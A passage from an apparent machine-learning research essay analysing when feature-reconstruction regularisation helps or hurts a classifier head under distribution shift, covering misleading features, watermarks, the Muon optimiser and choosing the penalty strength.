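If a feature merely stops being informative, equal weights lose nothing here. The ten-class experiment by Addepalli and colleagues fits this pattern, since accuracy from the digits alone went up after FRR training. If a feature becomes misleading, equal weights reduce the head's accuracy to chance, whichever feature has changed. The maximum-margin head is always wrong if the misleading feature is x₁ and always right otherwise, so its average accuracy is 1 − q, where q is the probability that the misleading feature is x₁. Equal weights do better on average only if q is above one half, although someone who can't risk total failure might choose them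 anyway.

Nobody has tested FRR on data where the simple feature stays reliable and the complex one misleads. The closest evidence comes from research on optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon, which learns features more evenly, helped when the misleading pixel was bright and hurt when it was faint. FRR could do similar damage with the watermarks. If a backbone had seen enough data to memorise the watermarks, the penalty would reward the head for using them alongside the digit, much as it rewards the use of irrelevant features.

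The strength of the penalty determines how much the head hedges. A few labelled images from the setting where the network will be used are enough to choose that strength, and the best choice might be a strong penalty or none at all.
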